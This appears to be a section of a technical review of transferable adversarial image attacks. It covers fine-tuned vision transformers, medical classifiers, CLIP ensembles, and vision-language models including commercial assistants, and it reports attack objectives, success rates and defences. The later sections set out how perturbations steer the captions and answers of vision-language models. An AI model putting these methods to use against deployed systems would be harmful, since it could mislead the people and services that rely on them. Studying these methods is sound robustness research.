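Zheng and colleagues used vision transformers that had learned from ImageNet in three ways. AugReg learned from labels, DINO learned to give matching representations to altered versions of a picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. A transformer represents each patch of a picture as a vector called a token. The attack, DTA, lowers the similarity between clean and perturbed tokens at layer k:

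similarity = average over tokens of cos(g_k(x), g_k(x + δ))

DTA starts by attacking the first layer for three steps and stops if the similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks every layer from a third of the way through the network onwards, then starts again on the four with the lowest similarity. The choice of layers matters because the most vulnerable ones were early in MAE, in the middle of DINO and late in AugReg. On CIFAR-10, attacks that produced lower similarity in the parent succeeded more often on its descendants, so the attacker can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed without access to the target.

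The table gives the share of wrong answers at a budget of 10, averaged over ten datasets that include birds, cars, aircraft, food and house numbers.

| Parent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |

These figures include mistakes the targets would have made without an attack, but the damage is still severe. Most of the CIFAR-10 error rates are close to 90%, the rate for a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture in a balanced ten-class dataset. Zheng and colleagues tuned the attack's settings and reported the best results, so an attacker who cannot test the target might do somewhat worse.

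On average, LoRA and AdaptFormer leave a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, as the paper concludes, but almost all of the difference comes from DINO. About nine tenths of DINO's increase in vulnerability from full fine-tuning to LoRA comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On house numbers, DTA caused errors on 37.1% of images after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning can therefore remove much of an inherited weakness, perhaps most easily when the new images look unlike the pretraining images, but it usually did not in these tests.

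The results were very different for PAP, an older attack that adds one fixed pattern to every picture. It caused errors on 94.7% of images for fully fine-tuned descendants of MAE but only 23.0% for those of DINO. Over four datasets, DTA's success against descendants of AugReg fell from 93.1% on a small transformer to 75.3% on a large one. The figure for the middle size is uncertain, because the paper gives 88.3% in this comparison but its main results for the same datasets average 95.1%.

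Arakelyan and colleagues tested a wider range of parents, training 352 classifiers from 21 public pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of pets and flowers. In half of the training recipes they tuned all the weights, and in the rest they tuned only one or three new final layers. Their "backbone attack" uses only the parent and perturbs a picture to move its representation away from that of the clean picture. They compared it with attacks on proxy models, which are other classifiers fine-tuned from the same parent.

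Proxy attacks came close to white-box success when the target's owner had trained only the final layers. They were much weaker when the owner had trained all the weights, and knowing more about that training hardly helped. The backbone attack remained effective in both cases, possibly because two models fine-tuned from the same parent can change in different directions and end up further from each other than from the parent. The attacks' objectives may also explain the difference, since the proxy attacks targeted final class scores while the backbone attack targeted representations, and attacks on representations often transfer better anyway.

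Two of the paper's other comparisons are less informative than they seem. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack beats the Square Attack, a strong query-based method, but they allowed the Square Attack only ten queries per image. When Suya and colleagues reran it in another setting, it needed 2,317 queries on average. Arakelyan and colleagues also find that knowing the parent's weights is about as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except its weights. However, their proxies for the second case started from the same public ResNet-50 as the targets, so both attackers benefited from the parent.

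*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) gives further evidence that these weaknesses last. Its attack, AdvEncoder, still worked after full fine-tuning and after pruning that removed 10% to 70% of the target's parameters. But none of these experiments includes similar targets trained from scratch, which might have been just as easy to fool.

### Medical classifiers with and without ImageNet weights

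*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) compares networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. The Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks were trained to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. The attacks were untargeted and used no queries.

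The perturbation budget was about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, because larger changes became visible. Bortsova and colleagues measured performance as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every diseased image ranks below every healthy one. They also shuffled each perturbation's pixels to make noise of equal strength. At this budget, the noise lowered AUC by at most 0.01, so damage to the image alone explains almost none of the results.

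In the table, the source and target models were trained on the same medical images. In each pair of figures, the first is the AUC under attack when the two models have the same architecture, and the second is the AUC when their architectures differ.

| Target started from | Source started from | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
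| ImageNet | random weights | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| random weights | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| random weights | random weights | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| random weights | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |

The attack on the eye classifiers was strongest when the source and target models had started in the same way, and shared ImageNet pretraining made it much stronger still. It completely reversed the target's ranking when both models were pretrained, and lowered the target's AUC to 0.44 when neither was. The same pretrained target kept an AUC of 0.80 against a source trained from scratch, so pretraining alone did not make it fragile.

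When the source and target models had the same architecture, attacks were more successful if both models were pretrained or both were trained from scratch. This held in all six comparisons, including the two for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues describe tissue as the exception because attacks between pretrained models were weaker there than attacks between models trained from scratch. But a pretrained tissue classifier was still more vulnerable to attacks from a pretrained source than from one trained from scratch. When the architectures differed, using the same type of training for both models made a clear difference for eye images and for pretrained chest classifiers, but little or none elsewhere.

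ImageNet pretraining made attacks on eye and chest images transfer better even between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which cannot start from the same weights, so shared starting weights cannot explain the whole effect. Bortsova and colleagues think the networks retain similar features from ImageNet. They also note that attacks between pretrained models were strongest on the tasks where pretraining had improved accuracy most, although three medical tasks are too few to establish that pattern.

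These source models were trained on the target's own training images, so the attackers were not restricted. A harder test split the data in half, then trained the targets on a tenth of one half and the sources on all of the other. Against a source with the same architecture, the pretrained eye classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The AUC of the eye classifier trained from scratch barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was only slightly better than guessing before the attack. The chest classifiers allow a fairer comparison because their AUCs before the attack were closer. The pretrained one fell from 0.69 to 0.58, and the one trained from scratch fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

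The results from models trained from scratch support the barrier view. Bortsova and colleagues also attacked larger target models trained from scratch, using source models with the same architecture trained on a separate half of the same dataset. The drop in AUC was only 71% as large for eye images, 70% for chest images and 43% for tissue images as when both models were trained on the same half. Training on different images therefore substantially reduced the damage, even though the type of image and the diagnostic task stayed the same. An attacker with only everyday photographs would presumably do worse, but the study didn't test this. It also used only simple output-layer attacks, and better attack objectives might recover some of the lost success.

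The results also make it harder to interpret the 2019 attack from a chest X-ray model on ImageNet classifiers. Medical networks commonly start from ImageNet weights, and if that source model did, the attack would have succeeded partly because of what the model retained from ImageNet.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers of systems at real risk of attack consider avoiding standard architectures, public training data and pretraining, but only alongside other defences and if accuracy does not suffer much. The accuracy condition is hard to meet when data are scarce, as it was for the eye classifiers trained on a tenth of the data.

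These studies include no comparable experiment on satellite or industrial images. The nearest evidence outside medicine comes from the CDTA attack described earlier. Against classifiers trained from scratch, it succeeded on most bird images but far fewer flower images. An attack can therefore achieve a high success rate without shared weights, though some targets without them are much harder to fool.

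### Parents hardened against attack

An owner who fine-tunes a public model usually cannot change how someone else pretrained it. For this reason, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) both study defences that the owner can apply during fine-tuning. The owner can also choose a public model that its makers have hardened by adversarial training.

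Zheng and colleagues tested models fine-tuned from one such parent, a transformer hardened at a budget of 8. DTA's success rate fell below 30% on fully fine-tuned models and below 45% on those tuned with LoRA, even though DTA used a larger budget of 10. The earlier success rates of over 90% therefore depend on the parent's weaknesses as well as on the attacker's access to it.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* reports a smaller effect. Hardening the parent only slightly weakened AdvEncoder's low-visibility perturbations, and strengthening the attack restored its success. Hardening did not affect a version of the attack that changes one visible patch of the image. Hardening against changes of a given size protects less against larger changes or changes of another kind, which may explain some of the disagreement.

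Zheng and colleagues also hardened targets by training them on DTA's adversarial examples during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy under DTA was 87.8% to 94.5%, compared with 8% to 25% for ordinary fine-tuned models. Clean accuracy for the AugReg and DINO descendants was 90.5% and 89.1%, 7 to 9 points lower than after similar training with PAP's weaker examples. The test covers attacks that resemble those used in training, so it does not show how accurate the models would be under an attack designed to get around the defence.

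### Source models trained on the web

CLIP is a model that learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and another does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with that of a short text for each class, such as "an image of a cat", and chooses the closest. It can therefore classify pictures from a dataset it wasn't trained on.

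X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses many CLIP models to make one perturbation that works on every picture. For an untargeted attack, it lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors. At each step it selects a few source models from a pool of 16, 32 or 64, according to the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n ÷ nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the recent average similarity for model i, nᵢ is how often the attack has chosen that model, and n is the total number of choices. A model scores highly if the pattern does not yet fool it or if the attack has rarely chosen it. The budget was 12.

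Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on nine CLIP models outside the pool. They measured success as the share of correct answers lost, averaged over eight datasets that include food, cars, road signs and scenes.

| Source models | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ImageNet classifiers (an earlier method) | 79.3% | 30.9% | 28.5% | 50.8% |
| One CLIP model | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
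| Pool of 16 CLIP models | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 69.2% |
| Pool of 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| Pool of 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 75.6% |

Web-scale training alone gave the attacker no clear advantage, since a single CLIP model did about as well as three ImageNet classifiers. The comparison is not controlled, because Huang and colleagues took the earlier method's patterns from published work. The larger gains came from using many varied source models. How the attack selected them mattered less, since choosing at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%.

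Huang and colleagues describe this as transfer across data, domains, models and tasks at once, but most of it is close to in-domain by the definition used here. The pictures come from many datasets, but the source and target models were all trained on captioned web images, and none of the nine targets was trained specifically on cars or road signs. Four of the nine were trained on collections that were also used to train models in the pool of 64, and the other five on a collection that none of the source models used. The results show that one pattern can disrupt many general-purpose models, but they do not cover a specialist model trained on private images.

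Two further results support the view that the source model's training matters more than the images used to build the attack. Replacing ImageNet pictures with another photograph collection during the attack lowered average success only from 69.2% to 65.4%. Source models trained on satellite images produced patterns that looked like satellite images. This fits the earlier explanation that success across domains depends on how much the models' features overlap.

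For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues chose ten sentences and trained a separate pattern for each. They added the sentence to the target's list of classes and counted a success when the perturbed picture matched that sentence most closely. Success averaged 80.4% with the pool of 64, ranging from 54.5% on cars to 100% on CIFAR-10. This average was higher than the untargeted 75.6%, which seems to contradict the finding that targeted attacks are harder.

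The test removes the main obstacle to targeted attacks on foreign classes. Every CLIP model can represent the attacker's sentence, so the attacker needs no proxy for a missing class. The targeted measure can reach 100% on CIFAR-10, but the untargeted one normally cannot, because a model reduced to guessing among ten classes still gets about 10% right. The targeted rate from this test may not apply to a classifier with a fixed list of private classes.

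### When the answer is text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Many of them pass the picture through a CLIP encoder and give the result to a language model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes two ways of aiming an attack at a chosen sentence c. With CLIP's image encoder f and text encoder h, the attacker can look for the δ that maximises

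cos(f(x + δ), h(c))

Alternatively, the attacker can use an image generator to make a picture of c and match the perturbed image's vector to that picture's.

Text answers don't come from a fixed list of classes, so researchers must decide what counts as success. One solution is to turn the task back into classification. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) instructs the model to "respond with only the category name" when it tests CIFAR-10 pictures. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) counts an answer as a perfect hit if it contains only the target class, such as "hen". Other studies score how closely a caption resembles the attacker's sentence, or how much the caption's quality drops. The same attack can look very different depending on the measure.

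Huang and colleagues measured damage with CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people. They used BLEU-4 to measure agreement with the attacker's sentence. BLEU-4 compares runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives results for photographs of everyday scenes, using the pool of 64 source models.

| Target | CIDEr drop, untargeted pattern | CIDEr drop, targeted patterns | BLEU-4 with attacker's sentence |
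|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3% | 70.7% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA | 29.6% | 45.9% | 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 40.2% | 11.3 |

These BLEU-4 scores are low, although Huang and colleagues say that the answers "closely match" the attacker's text. BLEU-4 gives little credit for a paraphrase, so some answers may have had the intended meaning in different words. The patterns clearly damage the captions, but the evidence that they produce the intended sentence is weaker. The percentages are not comparable with error rates for classifiers, because they measure a drop in CIDEr rather than the share of pictures fooled.

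Success also depended heavily on the target model and the task. On VizWiz, a dataset of questions about photographs, the untargeted pattern lowered BLIP-2's accuracy by 67.3% but MiniGPT-4's by only 4.0%. Both models use encoders from the CLIP family, so the difference probably comes partly from the components after the encoder.

Commercial systems are a harder test because outsiders know less about them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* used a single CLIP model to attack image-search services from Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. On each of the four search services, over 40% of the results exactly matched the target concept. Mao and colleagues measured much lower average misclassification rates on commercial services in 2022, but the two studies used different services, attacks and criteria.

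*SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint, *A Frustratingly Simple yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, whose title claims a still higher success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That number means little without the criterion for success, since an answer that mentions the target object is a very different result from one that describes the attacker's whole scene. Commercial models trained on web images also probably differ less from CLIP than a specialised medical classifier would.

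Whether a test is black-box can depend on the target's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, which is also the source model for the CLIP-based attacks in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, so those attacks work directly on part of both targets. The paper also includes newer systems with other encoders, such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, as well as the commercial GPT-5.4. These are a harder test of transfer.

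*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) includes a small comparison of its attack across general-purpose encoders. The attack succeeded on 82% of trials with CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% with EVA-CLIP (a CLIP variant), 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The last three rates are 63%, 55% and 48% of the first, which suggests that changing the encoder can substantially reduce success even without a move to a specialised domain. The paper describes the figures as preliminary, and the encoders differ in size and architecture as well as in training.
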